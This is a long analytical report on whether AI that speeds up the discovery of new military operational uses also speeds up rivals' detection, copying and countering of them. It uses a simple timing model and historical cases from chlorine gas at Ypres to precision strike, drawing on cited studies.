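# Does AI that speeds up the exploitation of military advantages also speed up copying and countermeasures?

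## What is a new operational use, and how do rivals take its advantage away?

Military advantage depends on equipment and on what a force has learned to do with it. A tank, a drone or targeting software is a capability. An operational use is a way of employing that capability, including which units carry it, what they aim it at, when they use it and what they combine it with. Two armies can own the same machine for years before either finds a use for it that wins ground. Some analysts expect artificial intelligence to speed up the search for such uses so much that the army with the best AI pulls away from all others. Others expect rivals to use the same AI to notice, copy and defeat each new use, so that advantages arrive more often and end sooner.

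### Capabilities and uses

Militaries have often taken a long time to learn to use a new weapon well. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) gives two examples, the early laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War and the US Navy's first attempts at networked battle management. Both were technically sound well before the services used them widely. Long test cycles, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine (a force's official account of how it fights) kept them in trials and niche roles for years. A new use can also appear without new equipment. Kreps describes an American soldier on an exercise in the Pacific who paired a reconnaissance drone with a first-person-view drone, a small craft steered through its onboard camera, to improve targeting. The soldier had not been told or trained to do this.

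Exploitation means finding a new operational use, fielding it and getting results from it. "AI-compressed exploitation" would mean AI doing much of this work in days or weeks instead of years. A model would propose many ways of combining the sensors, weapons and software that a force already owns, and test them in simulation or against records from exercises. The force would then send out the combinations that passed as a software update or a page of instructions.

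That speed-up is the premise of the question, but nobody has established it as a fact, and the evidence so far is indirect. Kreps reports that Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for detecting objects in drone video, went from training algorithms to live use in under a year. She also reports that the developers of Delta, a Ukrainian system that merges drone, satellite and sensor data, deliver updates in days. These cases show armies fielding AI quickly, but AI did not discover the use in any of them. The Pacific soldier's pairing worked in permissive conditions, and Kreps warns that quick adoption leaves little time to try a tactic against an enemy who jams or spoofs signals. If a force finds a use in a week and never tests it against resistance, an opponent may be able to break it just as quickly.

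### Detecting, copying and countering

A rival facing a new use must first detect it by noticing that something has changed and working out what. It can then copy the use for its own forces, or counter it with a change in equipment, software or tactics that removes most of the effect. Each task has different requirements, so each takes a different amount of time. Detection needs evidence and someone willing to believe it, copying may need factories and trained units, and countering sometimes needs only a cheap fix. The window is the time from the first visible use until the rival has fielded an effective copy or counter. An advantage is decisive if its window lasts longer than its owner needs to turn it into a result that the rival cannot reverse. A decisive strategic advantage is a much larger lead that lets one actor impose its will on all others.

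The German chlorine attack near the Belgian town of Ypres in April 1915 is a good case for timing these clocks. Germany already had the chemical industry, but its army had spent six months failing to gain an advantage from it. *Chemical Warfare in World War 1* (Heller, 1984) describes two of the failures. On 27 October 1914 the Germans fired 3,000 shells with an irritant filling at British troops near Neuve-Chapelle, who never suspected a chemical attack. On 31 January 1915 they fired over 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians at Bolimov, where the cold kept the liquid from vaporising. The chemist Fritz Haber then proposed the new operational use, which was to release chlorine, a common industrial product, from commercial gas cylinders and let the wind carry it.

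German troops released 150 tonnes of chlorine north of Ypres on 22 April 1915, according to *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015). Two French divisions collapsed, leaving a gap in the line that Heller puts at over four miles wide. Jones says the Germans advanced two and a half miles by nightfall, the largest advance since trench warfare began, while Heller says four and a half. The lower figure fits better with infantry who set off in the early evening and moved cautiously for fear of their own gas. The Germans took thousands of prisoners but did not capture Ypres. Their high command had planned an experiment with limited objectives and had no reserves ready to push through the gap.

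The Allies failed to detect the gas attack in advance but tentatively identified the gas within a day. Jones notes that at least two German deserters had given the French detailed information and had even produced rudimentary gas masks. *Gases in Modern Warfare* (1918), by the editors of the Journal of the American Medical Association, recalled that the Allies had "scarcely credited" the first reports. They had some reason for doubt, since every earlier chemical attack had been feeble. According to the Western Front Association's *Apparatus Of Gas Warfare* (2008), British headquarters told its troops on 23 April that the gas was probably chlorine (the page misprints the year as 1916), and French investigators confirmed this on 25 April from captured respirators.

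The same British instruction told soldiers to counter the gas by breathing through a field dressing wetted with bicarbonate of soda or, failing that, with urine or water. The French had the first of 100,000 gauze masks on the way to the front within three days. Heller finds that when the Germans released more gas on 24 April and again in May, they gained no more than a few hundred yards beyond the limit of their first advance.

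But the early masks were poor. According to a wartime report in Scientific American's *Defense against Poison Gas, 1915*, volunteers made over a million cotton-wool respirators, which reached Flanders towards the end of April but did not protect men against dense gas. Heller puts the defenders' casualties in the later attacks at over 5,900, nearly double the attackers'. How long the advantage lasted therefore depends on which effect one measures. Chlorine emptied whole trenches on 22 April, and within days wet cloth had largely stopped that, but chlorine went on injuring people for much longer. Hoods soaked in a neutralising solution began to arrive in May, and by November every British soldier in France had an improved version.

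German equipment also helped the Allies design their masks. German infantry who followed a gas cloud had to carry protection against it, and the British scientist John Haldane came back from France with a captured German respirator, according to the Western Front Association. When a new use of a weapon endangers its own users, they tend to bring a counter to the battlefield, where the enemy can capture it.

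The British took 156 days to copy the German gas attack. Jones writes that the Germans had believed the Allies lacked the chemical plant to reply in kind. The British cabinet approved the use of gas five days after the attack, but the army then had to raise and train special companies of engineers, find the gas and install the cylinders. It attacked at Loos, in northern France, on 25 September 1915, with 5,500 cylinders holding 150 tons of chlorine (Jones and the Western Front Association give this date; Heller gives the 24th).

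On the right of the attack, the cloud lingered in the German trenches and helped the infantry advance, but on the left it drifted back over the British. Jones counts seven British soldiers killed by the gas and no reported German deaths, with over 2,500 British soldiers in hospital as gas cases, though most were more frightened than hurt. The British captured Loos but did not break through, and like the Germans in April, they had no reserves at hand. They were also using their copied weapon against an army that had masks from the start, although Heller's sources describe those masks breaking down as the gas lingered.

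The Allies could blunt the new use months before they could copy it. How fast they could copy it depended on cylinders, gas supply, training and wind, and had little to do with ideas. A brilliant adviser might have proposed the wet cloth on the first evening, but could have done much less to speed up the British gas attack at Loos.

### The models in question

The AI at issue is mainly large models that developers train with large amounts of data and computing power. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, and its developer often keeps it on its own servers and sells access. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, are public. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce some of its ability. It gives developers a way to catch up with a stronger model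 even if they can only put questions to it.

### The case that advantages only get shorter

Because AI is general-purpose, a model that can propose a new way to use drones can also search sensor records for unusual patterns, infer the tactic behind them, plan how to copy it and look for its weak points. AI that speeds up the leader's thinking should therefore speed up the rival's too. The rival also has an easier job, because it knows that the use works and has an example to study. The Germans needed six months and several failures to find a way of using gas that captured ground, while British headquarters needed about a day to identify the gas and suggest a remedy.

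Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain, makes a similar argument about AI itself in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He points out that physicists have understood fission for nearly a century, yet only nine countries have built nuclear weapons, because governments can deny others the materials. But the ingredients of AI are sold commercially around the world, and researchers publish their methods. He estimates that open-weight models are only three months behind the best models. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside developers produced adapted versions within weeks.

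Those who hold this view also argue that a defender can guard against surprise by looking for new uses before an enemy tries them. In 1915 British scientists worked through the poisons that Germany might try next, including phosgene, and by November every soldier had a helmet that neutralised it. A German phosgene attack in December failed against the improved helmets, so Germany had no window of advantage over the British.

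### The case that the first mover gains more

The opposing argument is that the side that finds a use chooses when to reveal it, and the rival cannot study it until then. AI shortens the leader's search while it is still secret, but the rival can begin to respond only after the first strike. Suppose the leader finds twenty uses in a month and holds them all back. It can release them together, with its reserves in place, and the rival must then identify and counter all twenty at once while its forces are giving way.

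Ypres can also support this side. The wet cloth came quickly, but the gap in the line had been open since the evening before. Heller calls the attack one of the war's greatest tactical surprises and says the surprise was used for what amounted to an experiment. It is impossible to know whether fresh divisions would have taken the town, but a few days would plausibly have been enough for an army that had prepared to use them. AI is supposed to improve that kind of preparation.

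A country can have a capability and still fail to anticipate how a rival will use it, as the British did with mustard gas. Jones writes that the British tested it on cats in 1916 and rejected it as not lethal enough. German researchers had the same doubts but noticed how long the liquid lingered, and Haber proposed using it to disrupt the attacks that Germany expected from the Allies in the summer of 1917. On the night of 12 July, the Germans fired 50,000 mustard shells into Ypres. Over 2,000 British soldiers reached casualty stations within a day, and the Germans reported that the British guns were almost silent for two days. According to the Western Front Association, the British first fired mustard gas of their own manufacture in September 1918, about fourteen months after the German attack.

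Dotterrer stresses how fast ideas spread, but he ends up close to the first-mover side. He reasons that if everyone has the ideas, the side that fields them fastest wins. He cites a Defense Department directive to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their public release, and he thinks fitting a general model to a particular military problem depends on tacit knowledge specific to each organisation. On that view, two armies with identical models could still field new ideas at quite different speeds.

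### Secrecy and access

The two sides differ mostly over whether a leader can keep its new uses secret until it strikes, and whether rivals would find them independently (rediscovery). Rivals cannot begin to respond to a use until they know about it, so if it stays secret and they do not rediscover it, the first-mover argument applies in full. The head start shrinks if uses leak, or if a capable model would suggest the same ones to anyone who asked. A leak helps a rival only if the rival believes it, as the case of the 1915 deserters shows.

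Once a rival has seen the new use, how fast it can respond depends on its access to AI models. The claim that AI speeds up both sides equally assumes that both have comparable AI. The claim is weaker if only the leader has a frontier model, and regains strength to the extent that open-weight releases and distillation close the gap. Even a rival with an equal model may see nothing until the first strike. The result then depends on how much the leader can do before the rival's first effective response.

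## What determines how long an advantage lasts and whether it decides anything?

Whether an advantage is decisive depends on how long some things take relative to others. The simple model below, developed for this report, shows which of these times AI would have to change. It leaves out most of what happens in a war, and its figures are illustrations, not estimates.

### Three lengths of time

The window, W, has three parts. Once the rival has detected the use, it needs design time to find an answer that works, and fielding time to produce the answer, distribute it and train people. So:

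W = detection time + design time + fielding time

A rival can work on a copy and a countermeasure at the same time, and whichever is ready first ends the advantage. After the German gas attack at Ypres, the countermeasure came first, as soldiers were using wet cloths for protection months before the British attacked with gas.

L is the interval between one new use by the leader and the next. Conversion time, C, is how long the leader needs to secure an irreversible result, such as the destruction of a fleet.

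An advantage is decisive if W is greater than C. The leader has at least one unanswered use for a share of the time equal to W/L, capped at 1. If the leader reveals a use every twelve months and the rival answers each in six, the leader has an edge half the time. If the rival takes longer than L, the leader reveals the next use before the rival has answered the last one, and so always has an edge. W/L is also the average number of unanswered uses at any moment.

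W leaves out the time that a use stays hidden. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models AI companies that might agree to pace their research, includes this time as a lag between having a capability and deploying it. In the model, a longer lag lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

### A worked example

Suppose the rival needs one month to detect a use, two months to design a response and three months to field it. The leader reveals a use every twelve months and needs three months to convert each one. The table shows what happens when AI speeds up different parts of this contest while C stays at three months.

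| Case | W (months) | L (months) | Average uses unanswered | Share of time with at least one | Does W exceed C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 12 | 0.5 | 50% | Yes |
| Both sides four times faster | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 50% | No |
| Only the leader four times faster | 6 | 3 | 2 | 100% | Yes |
| Rival detects and designs ten times faster | 0.1 + 0.2 + 3 = 3.3 | 12 | 0.28 | 28% | Barely |
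| Leader four times faster, rival detects and designs ten times faster | 3.3 | 3 | 1.1 | 100% | Barely |

When both sides become four times faster, the leader has an edge for the same share of the time as before, but no single edge lasts long enough to produce a result that takes three months. The advantages become decisive again only if C, the time needed to produce a result, also falls to less than a month and a half. If AI divided all three lengths by four, the same contest would run in a quarter of the time. So speeding up discovery and response equally keeps the ratio of W to L the same, but whether an advantage is decisive depends on the ratio of W to C, which can still change.

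If only the leader speeds up, each window still lasts six months, but two windows are open at once on average. This assumes that the rival can work on every response in parallel. If it could handle only one at a time, the first window would last six months, the second nine and the third twelve, and the backlog would grow for as long as the leader kept going. AI eases part of this problem because a military can run many copies of a model at once, but test ranges, factories and instructors are harder to multiply.

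Real windows of advantage vary in length, and economists have modelled a similar contest in which the length is random. *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (Krugman, 1979) describes a rich North that invents products and a poorer South that learns to make them. The number of known products grows at a rate g, and the South copies the products that only the North can make at a rate μ. *Endogenous Product Cycles* (Grossman and Helpman, 1989) restates the result that the share of products only the North can make settles at g/(g + μ). If g is 10 per cent a year and μ is 20 per cent, the share is a third, and it remains a third if both rates quadruple.

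In Grossman and Helpman's own version, copiers pick their targets at random, so nobody knows when a particular product will lose its protection. Adding this randomness to the worked example weakens the result for equal speed-ups. If windows vary randomly around an average of six months, the chance that one outlasts a three-month conversion is 61 per cent. With an average of a month and a half, the chance falls to 14 per cent. But the leader now reveals four uses a year instead of one, so it can expect 0.54 decisive advantages a year, against 0.61 before. That figure gets close to zero only with a much larger speed-up, falling to 0.07 if both sides become ten times faster.

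A moderate speed-up on both sides might therefore leave the leader with almost as many decisive openings as before, along with many more that close early. The leader could not tell them apart beforehand and would have to keep forces ready to exploit each one. Assuming that the rival responds at random probably overstates the leader's prospects, though, because a sensible rival would counter the most dangerous use first.

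These times also depend partly on how much each side chooses to spend. When Grossman and Helpman let firms decide how much to spend on inventing and copying, one of Krugman's conclusions about wages reversed. Similarly, a rival that the leader keeps surprising can spend more on detection, which would shorten the leader's window even without better AI.

### How often new uses arrive

The leader's search speed affects L but not W. Even its effect on L is smaller than one might expect, because good ideas may become scarcer as the search goes on. The best data on this come from software. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, modelled the discovery of vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker into a system. Both people and machines find many at first and then fewer. The rate falls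 as a power of search time, and the exponent determines how steeply.

For simple automated testing, which floods a program with varied inputs until it crashes, the model's exponent is three. Such a method can then find only a finite number of flaws, so running it faster only finds the same flaws sooner. For many people searching separately and pooling their results, the exponent is about 0.4, and the flaws never run out in the model. Even then, ten times as much searching finds only about four times as many flaws, since ten to the power 0.6 is roughly four.

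Nobody has measured the equivalent curve for military uses. If AI search resembles the automated testing, a leader might find many new uses quickly and then few more. If it resembles a large and varied group of people, L could stay short for years, though a tenfold increase in search would not shorten it tenfold.

The leader also has to field what it finds. In *The Quick and the Dead*, a report from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Clark, Crone and Patt write that in the US military, classification reviews take weeks, moving funding takes months, and milestone approvals take years. They argue that without a way to push changes out to the force, AI "simply thinks smarter or faster inside the same bottlenecks". The report advocates building such a system, but its point about delays holds whether or not one accepts that remedy. In the worked example, a leader that finds a use every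 week but fields one a year still has an L of twelve months.

### The rival's slowest step

AI is unlikely to shorten the three parts of the window equally, and could even lengthen detection. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) compares a secret weapons programme's ability to evade detection with the outside world's ability to detect it. AI could raise both. The paper describes one possible future in which the tools that help proliferators improve smoothly while detection improves in steps, and it stresses that surveillance always has physical limits. Detection could also lag if the leader disguises a new tactic with AI-generated decoys or false signals. If detection took three months instead of one while the rival designed its answer ten times faster, W would be 6.2 months, slightly longer than at the start.

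AI promises the most in design. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) reports that AI methods found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken more than a century at the earlier pace of about 2,500 a year. The paper predicts that uneven gains like this will leave defence programmes out of step with the pace at which science creates options for adversaries. But finding stable compounds is only an early step towards manufacturing them.

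A rival also designs faster when it can learn from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how a country that is behind in AI catches up. The follower closes the gap through its own research, at a rate a, and through diffusion of the leader's knowledge, at a rate δ times the remaining gap. Closing an initial gap G therefore takes ln(1 + δG/a)/δ. Diffusion helps most at the beginning and fades as the gap closes, so the follower has to close the last part mainly through its own research. In the paper's example with a twelve-month catch-up time, cutting either the follower's research or diffusion by a tenth adds about 0.6 months, so modest restrictions on a rival's sources of knowledge cause only a short delay.

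The time needed to field a countermeasure usually sets the minimum length of an advantage. In the worked example, instant detection and design would still leave a window of three months. Lohn and Jackson found much the same with software, using historical delays. About half of vulnerabilities had an exploit (code that takes advantage of the vulnerability) within 50 days. Patches, which remove vulnerabilities, tended to come sooner, but after 100 days only about half of all machines had patches for half of all vulnerabilities. Lohn and Jackson then changed the delays one at a time.

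Eliminating the delay in writing patches cut the peak share of exposed computers by only about 13 per cent, while making owners install patches five times faster cut it by about 25 per cent. (The paper also gives a "400 percent" fall in exposure at day 100, which cannot be literally right and presumably means a roughly fivefold difference.) When both patches and exploits were instantaneous, 30 per cent more systems were exposed at day 100 than in the historical case. Speeding up both sides equally helped the attackers because the defenders' slowest step, installing patches, had not changed. The exercise dates from 2022 and extrapolates from averages, so it is a better guide to which delay matters than to the size of the effect.

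More recent figures support this. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that the AI company Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers, for flaws. Anthropic told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and by 22 May 2026 they had patched 75. Some of the remaining patches were probably still in progress, but several maintainers asked the company to slow down, which shows that something other than finding flaws was holding them back.

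A rival with weaker AI models could still have the shorter minimum fielding time. According to the US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, operational pressure to deploy quickly and cheaply can produce better battlefield adaptation, although a shortage of key parts or talent can prevent it.

### Conversion time

AI's effect on how quickly the leader can exploit an advantage matters as much as its effect on the rival's response. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues that AI shortens the cycles of sensing and analysis, which it calls operational velocity. Finding the weak point, choosing targets and writing orders should take less time, but moving brigades, ammunition and fuel will take nearly as long unless the force also changes its transport.

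In the worked example, suppose that analysis and planning take one of the three months of conversion, and movement and fighting take the other two. Making analysis and planning four times faster cuts C to two and a quarter months. If the rival has also become four times faster, W is a month and a half, so the advantage still isn't decisive. Even instant analysis and planning would leave C at two months.

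If AI made all the thinking on both sides instantaneous, W would shrink to the rival's fielding time and C to the leader's physical conversion time. The advantage would then be decisive if the rival's fielding took longer than the leader's conversion, which would depend more on factories, training schools and roads than on the quality of either side's models.

The comparison will differ between kinds of conflict. On land, a tactic that breaks one kind of defence may need weeks of advance to achieve much, and the defender may be able to change tactics in days. In cyber conflict, Lohn and Jackson assume that malicious code, once written, spreads without meaningful delay, while owners take months to patch. An intruder can often steal or wipe data well within that time, but wiping a company's data rarely decides a war. An advantage can be decisive for a small objective and useless for a large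 one, so C means little until one specifies the result the leader wants.

The German command had no reserves ready at Ypres because, according to *The Second Battle of Ypres, 1915*, it thought a major breakthrough inconceivable. That gave the British general Smith-Dorrien time to plug the gap with newly arrived Canadian troops, as History of War's *Second battle of Ypres, 22 April-25 May 1915* recounts. The Allies therefore saved the position with ordinary infantry, before they had a proper answer to gas. A rival can defend against a new use by answering quickly, which shortens W, or by keeping reserves and depth, which lengthens C. Reserves and depth work even if the rival doesn't understand the new use.

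The leader can shorten C by preparing before the window opens. Stocks, reserves and orders already in place use up none of the window, as long as the preparations don't reveal the planned use. AI could provide something the German command lacked, an estimate of how well a new use might work. Commanders who know a breakthrough is plausible will have troops ready to exploit it. But a simulation that hasn't been tested against the enemy's real reaction may also lead them to prepare for breakthroughs that don't come.

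Armies in the First World War used gas repeatedly, though it was never decisive. According to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, the warring powers expected it to break defences and restore mobile warfare, but this "was definitely not fulfilled". They went on to produce more than 200,000 tonnes of chemical agents and used them in nearly every large battle.

### Where the model breaks

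The arithmetic assumes that each use works fully for a time and then stops working because the rival has responded to it, but some uses don't follow this pattern.

A rival may detect a use before the leader fields it, as the British did with phosgene in 1915. The warning shortens the window by the same amount. In the worked example, three months' warning would cut W from six months to three, so W would no longer exceed C. Early warning is common in software, where Lohn and Jackson report that about 80 per cent of vulnerabilities have a patch ready when the public learns of them. Defenders still have to install the patch, however. A researcher told the Apache Software Foundation about the Log4shell flaw on 24 November 2021, and Apache had a patch ready when it announced the flaw on 9 December. Four months later, many systems were still vulnerable.

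Counters are also often partial. Wet cloth gave only some protection against gas at Ypres, and the share of computers exposed to a software flaw shrinks gradually as owners install patches. It makes sense to count the window as closed once the remaining effect is too weak for the leader to convert. Using the advantage may still wear the rival down for years after that, but the model does not include that damage.

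The formulas also leave out money. In 1915 a gas attack required cylinders and specialists on one stretch of front, while the British had to equip every soldier in France. A rival that counters every attack on time can still lose if each counter costs more than the attack. Faster exploitation makes this worse. If both sides become four times faster, the leader has an edge for the same share of the time, but the rival pays for four counters a year instead of one. Some defenders will reasonably decide not to use a counter. Lohn and Jackson point out that an unreliable software patch can do as much damage as an attack, and that some organisations cannot tolerate the downtime needed to install one.

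The largest departure comes from uses that damage the rival's ability to respond. In *From Data to Victory*, published in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) recommend attacking an adversary's ability to analyse data as well as improving one's own. Their methods include poisoning its data, weakening its models and planting exploits in its computing infrastructure that can be activated in a conflict. If one such attack doubled the rival's response time, W in the worked example would rise from six months to twelve for every later use, and a leader revealing one use a year would never be without an edge. A second such attack would double W again. Windows are then no longer independent, because a brief advantage can lengthen the next. A rival that relies on AI for detection and design shortens the leader's windows while its systems work, but those systems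 are also a more valuable target. The rival can attack the leader's systems in the same way.

Finally, being copied can hurt the originator more than being first helped it. In Grossman and Helpman's model, the Southern firm that copies a product has lower costs, takes the whole market, and leaves the Northern inventor with no further sales. A military that discovers a cheap way to destroy expensive equipment faces a similar danger if it owns more of that equipment than its rival does. Suppose the leader gains one unit a month for six months. The rival then copies the method, and the leader loses two units a month for the six months it takes to field a counter. The leader ends up six units worse off than if it had never revealed the method. It avoids the loss only if it has its own counter ready before it strikes.

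## How long did copying and countering take before AI, and what set the pace?

Armies attacked with gas in 1915 had a rough countermeasure within days and copied the weapon within about five months. In four other cases between 1866 and 1991, the delays ranged from half a year to several decades. How much AI could change depends partly on what caused these delays.

### Four cases

By the 1860s the large European states all had railways and telegraph lines, but Clark and colleagues point out that only Prussia built the organisation to exploit them for war. Its general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned campaigns in peacetime, drew up timetables for calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier. In 1866 Prussia used five railway lines to bring its armies to the Austrian border, while Austria had only one, and won in seven weeks. In 1870 it moved about 460,000 men to the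 French border in eighteen days, while many French reservists were still looking for their regiments. Napoleon III surrendered at Sedan 45 days after France declared war.

Baron Stoffel, the French military attaché in Berlin, had been reporting on the Prussian system since 1866, but Paris did too little about it. France copied the system in earnest only after its defeat. It brought in general conscription in 1872 and reorganised its army by region in 1873, but it took until about 1890 for its general staff to get a chief who kept his post when ministers changed. The US Army had no general staff until 1903. As a countermeasure, France built forts along its new eastern border from 1874 to slow a German advance while it mobilised.

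The British responded much faster to the German magnetic mine of 1939. The mine lay on the seabed and exploded when a ship's steel hull disturbed the earth's magnetic field above it. British sweepers had equipment only for mines moored on cables. *Clearing the Coasts* dates the first losses to 10 September, when two merchant ships sank in a channel off the east coast that sweepers had already cleared. Six days later an explosion damaged the steamer City of Paris without piercing her hull. In *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*, a chapter of the official history of the naval war, Stephen Roskill takes this as confirmation that some of the mines were exploding merely because a ship was present.

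The British already understood the principle of the magnetic mine, having laid some off Zeebrugge in 1918. An official report of September 1919 urged steady experiments on ways of destroying such mines, and in July 1939 the navy tested a clumsy magnetic sweep that worked reasonably well on British ones. Britain and Germany both had the idea, as they did with radar-jamming foil in 1943. But a sweep must imitate the change in magnetism that fires a particular mine, which Roskill calls its "firing rule", and nobody in Britain knew the rule for the German mines.

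On the night of 22 November, a German aircraft dropped a mine at Shoeburyness on the Thames Estuary, according to *Fighting the Secret Weapons*. It landed on the mudflats, and Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry of the navy's mine establishment dismantled it the next day, 74 days after the first losses.

The British then fitted ships with electric coils that cancelled their magnetic field, which they called degaussing. A cheaper method was to draw a live cable up and down the hull, which temporarily magnetised it the opposite way. To clear the channels, pairs of wooden ships towed long cables and sent pulses of current through them, which exploded the mines in between. These methods were in service by the spring of 1940, about six months after the first losses. The Engineer's *November 1945* traces degaussing to pre-war research on the magnetism of ships, so the British had a head start.

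In the meantime the mines did harm but did not stop trade. Time's *World War*, a report from those weeks, describes the Port of London closing for several hours one day. But Warshipsresearch's *Merchant shipping still continued despite German mines off the British East coast* (2025) recounts a War Cabinet summary from early December, according to which losses were not rising and trade was holding steady. Britain began dropping its own magnetic mines in April 1940. That October the Germans introduced mines that responded to sound, and the British needed another countermeasure.

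The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Soviet intelligence knew about the bomb before Hiroshima, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist inside the American project, and other agents had passed on details of the plutonium design. The Soviet Union spent most of the four years obtaining uranium and building plants, and its first large plutonium reactor started up only in 1948. The US Central Intelligence Agency had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the United States overestimated its lead by almost four years. Nobody found a countermeasure that removed most of the bomb's effect.

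The last case is American precision strike, the combination of guided weapons with sensors and data networks that find targets for them. The United States used it on a large scale against Iraq in January 1991, and the war ended in six weeks. Soviet theorists had been writing about such a combination since the early 1980s. Iraq partly countered it during the war by hiding its mobile missile launchers and moving them often. In 1999 Serbian forces used decoys, scattered their vehicles and kept their radars switched off, and they shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft.

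None of this ended the American advantage. CNAS, a Washington think tank, judged in 2019 that it had given the United States decisive superiority over regional adversaries for more than two decades after the Cold War. Russia first showed a comparable long-range capability in combat in October 2015, when its ships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria. Clark and colleagues now call guided weapons and data networks a baseline part of every armed force. That is fair for large armed forces but exaggerated for small ones.

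| Case | First visible use | Detection | Countermeasure | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussian mobilisation by rail | June 1866 | Reported from 1866, taken seriously after 1870 | French forts, begun after 8 years | France, begun after 6 years; United States, 37 years |
| Magnetic mine | September 1939 | Type in 6 days, firing rule in 74 | About 6 months | 7 months, from Britain's own earlier design |
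| Atomic bomb | August 1945 | Before first use | None | 4 years |
| Precision strike | January 1991 | Foreseen in theory before 1991 | Partial, from the same war onwards | About 24 years (Russia) |

These cases were chosen because they are well documented and differ in kind, but that choice probably makes windows of advantage look longer than they usually were. Innovations become famous when they work and cause surprise. Enemies defeated many other innovations at the first attempt, and few historians write about those. The starting dates are also debatable. Counting precision strike from the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War would add nearly twenty years to the time Russia took.

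Urgency also varied. Britain was fighting for its supplies in 1939, and the Soviet Union treated the bomb as an emergency even in peacetime. The US Army of 1880 faced no rival that made a general staff seem urgent. The longest delays in the table therefore partly reflect some states' lack of urgency, and are weak evidence of how fast those states could have moved in a crisis.

### Is countering faster than copying?

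The gas attacks suggest that countering is faster than copying, but the other four cases give this only weak support. The magnetic mine fits narrowly, because Britain had a mine of its own almost ready for production. Partial countermeasures to precision strike appeared at once, but none removed most of its effect before rivals had begun to build similar forces. France started copying the Prussian army two years before it started its forts, and the bomb was copied but had no countermeasure.

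Some military advantages were probably easier to counter than others because they depended on a single physical step that a defender could interrupt cheaply. Gas has to reach the lungs, and a magnetic mine has to detect the hull. Fast mobilisation has no such weak point. A state whose neighbour can assemble an army in eighteen days has to assemble its own about as quickly, or build something to delay the neighbour. A defence against atomic bombers that stopped nine aircraft out of ten would still have lost a city to the tenth.

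A countermeasure also gives a rival less than a copy does. Gilli and Gilli (2019) observe in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, an article in the journal International Security, that a countermeasure only cancels the benefit an enemy draws from an innovation. A state that wants to control the air or send forces across an ocean needs its own aircraft or carriers. So a rival can end the leader's advantage by countering it without gaining the same capability, which may be enough for a defender.

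### What slows copying

The best-known general explanation is the political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build it and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. High unit costs keep out poorer states, and large organisational changes keep out even rich states whose officers have built their careers on the old methods. According to Horowitz, a state that cannot adopt an innovation can still counter it, find an ally or move towards neutrality.

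The theory fits the table fairly well. European states had already paid for their railways, so the obstacle to copying Prussia was organisational. The obstacle to copying the bomb was mostly industrial and financial, since an air force that already flew heavy bombers did not have to change much to carry it. Precision strike required both money and reorganisation, and it took longest to spread among the great powers.

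Horowitz tests the theory on aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, early twentieth-century battle fleets and suicide terrorism. Suicide terrorism is the most useful case for separating the two requirements because a bombing costs very little, so money alone can't explain why some armed groups haven't adopted it. Horowitz expects older groups with settled routines to resist it more than young ones, and he uses a group's age to measure how rigid it is.

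Andrea and Mauro Gilli dispute that measure in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of history and security. They argue that using age does not match the management research on which the theory draws, and that size is a better indicator of flexibility. The dispute matters because organisational capacity is easy to recognise once an army has succeeded or failed, but a theory that relies on it can predict little unless somebody can measure it beforehand.

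Gilli and Gilli also disagree with Horowitz's claim that particular technologies are not hard to copy. They think this was true in 1900 but no longer is. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Every added part can conflict with others, so a copier has to solve many small problems that do not show in a blueprint.

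They argue that copying now requires specialised laboratories, machine tools and engineers that a country cannot borrow from its civilian industry, and that the knowledge has become tacit, which means that people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. Soviet spies, for example, obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. When the United States tried to remake a material for its own nuclear warheads, few records of the process existed and most of the staff had left, so the job took ten years and more than $90 million.

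Their main evidence compares two copiers. Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in 1906 and made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and the head of its navy, Tirpitz, had obstructed research on turbines. Germany still produced equally good ships within three to five years. Gilli and Gilli calculate that at the Battle of Jutland in 1916 the British hit with 2.45 per cent of their shells and the Germans with 2.3 per cent (other counts put the Germans ahead).

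China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and it got hold of the F-117 that came down in Serbia. Even so, its J-20 entered service only in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. In 2019 Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 still inferior, with a shape that radar could detect more easily and engines that fell short of the design, although China had spent about $22 billion on developing engines between 2010 and 2015. Copying did not save much money either. Gilli and Gilli estimated that a J-20 cost $100–120 million, against $143 million for an F-22.

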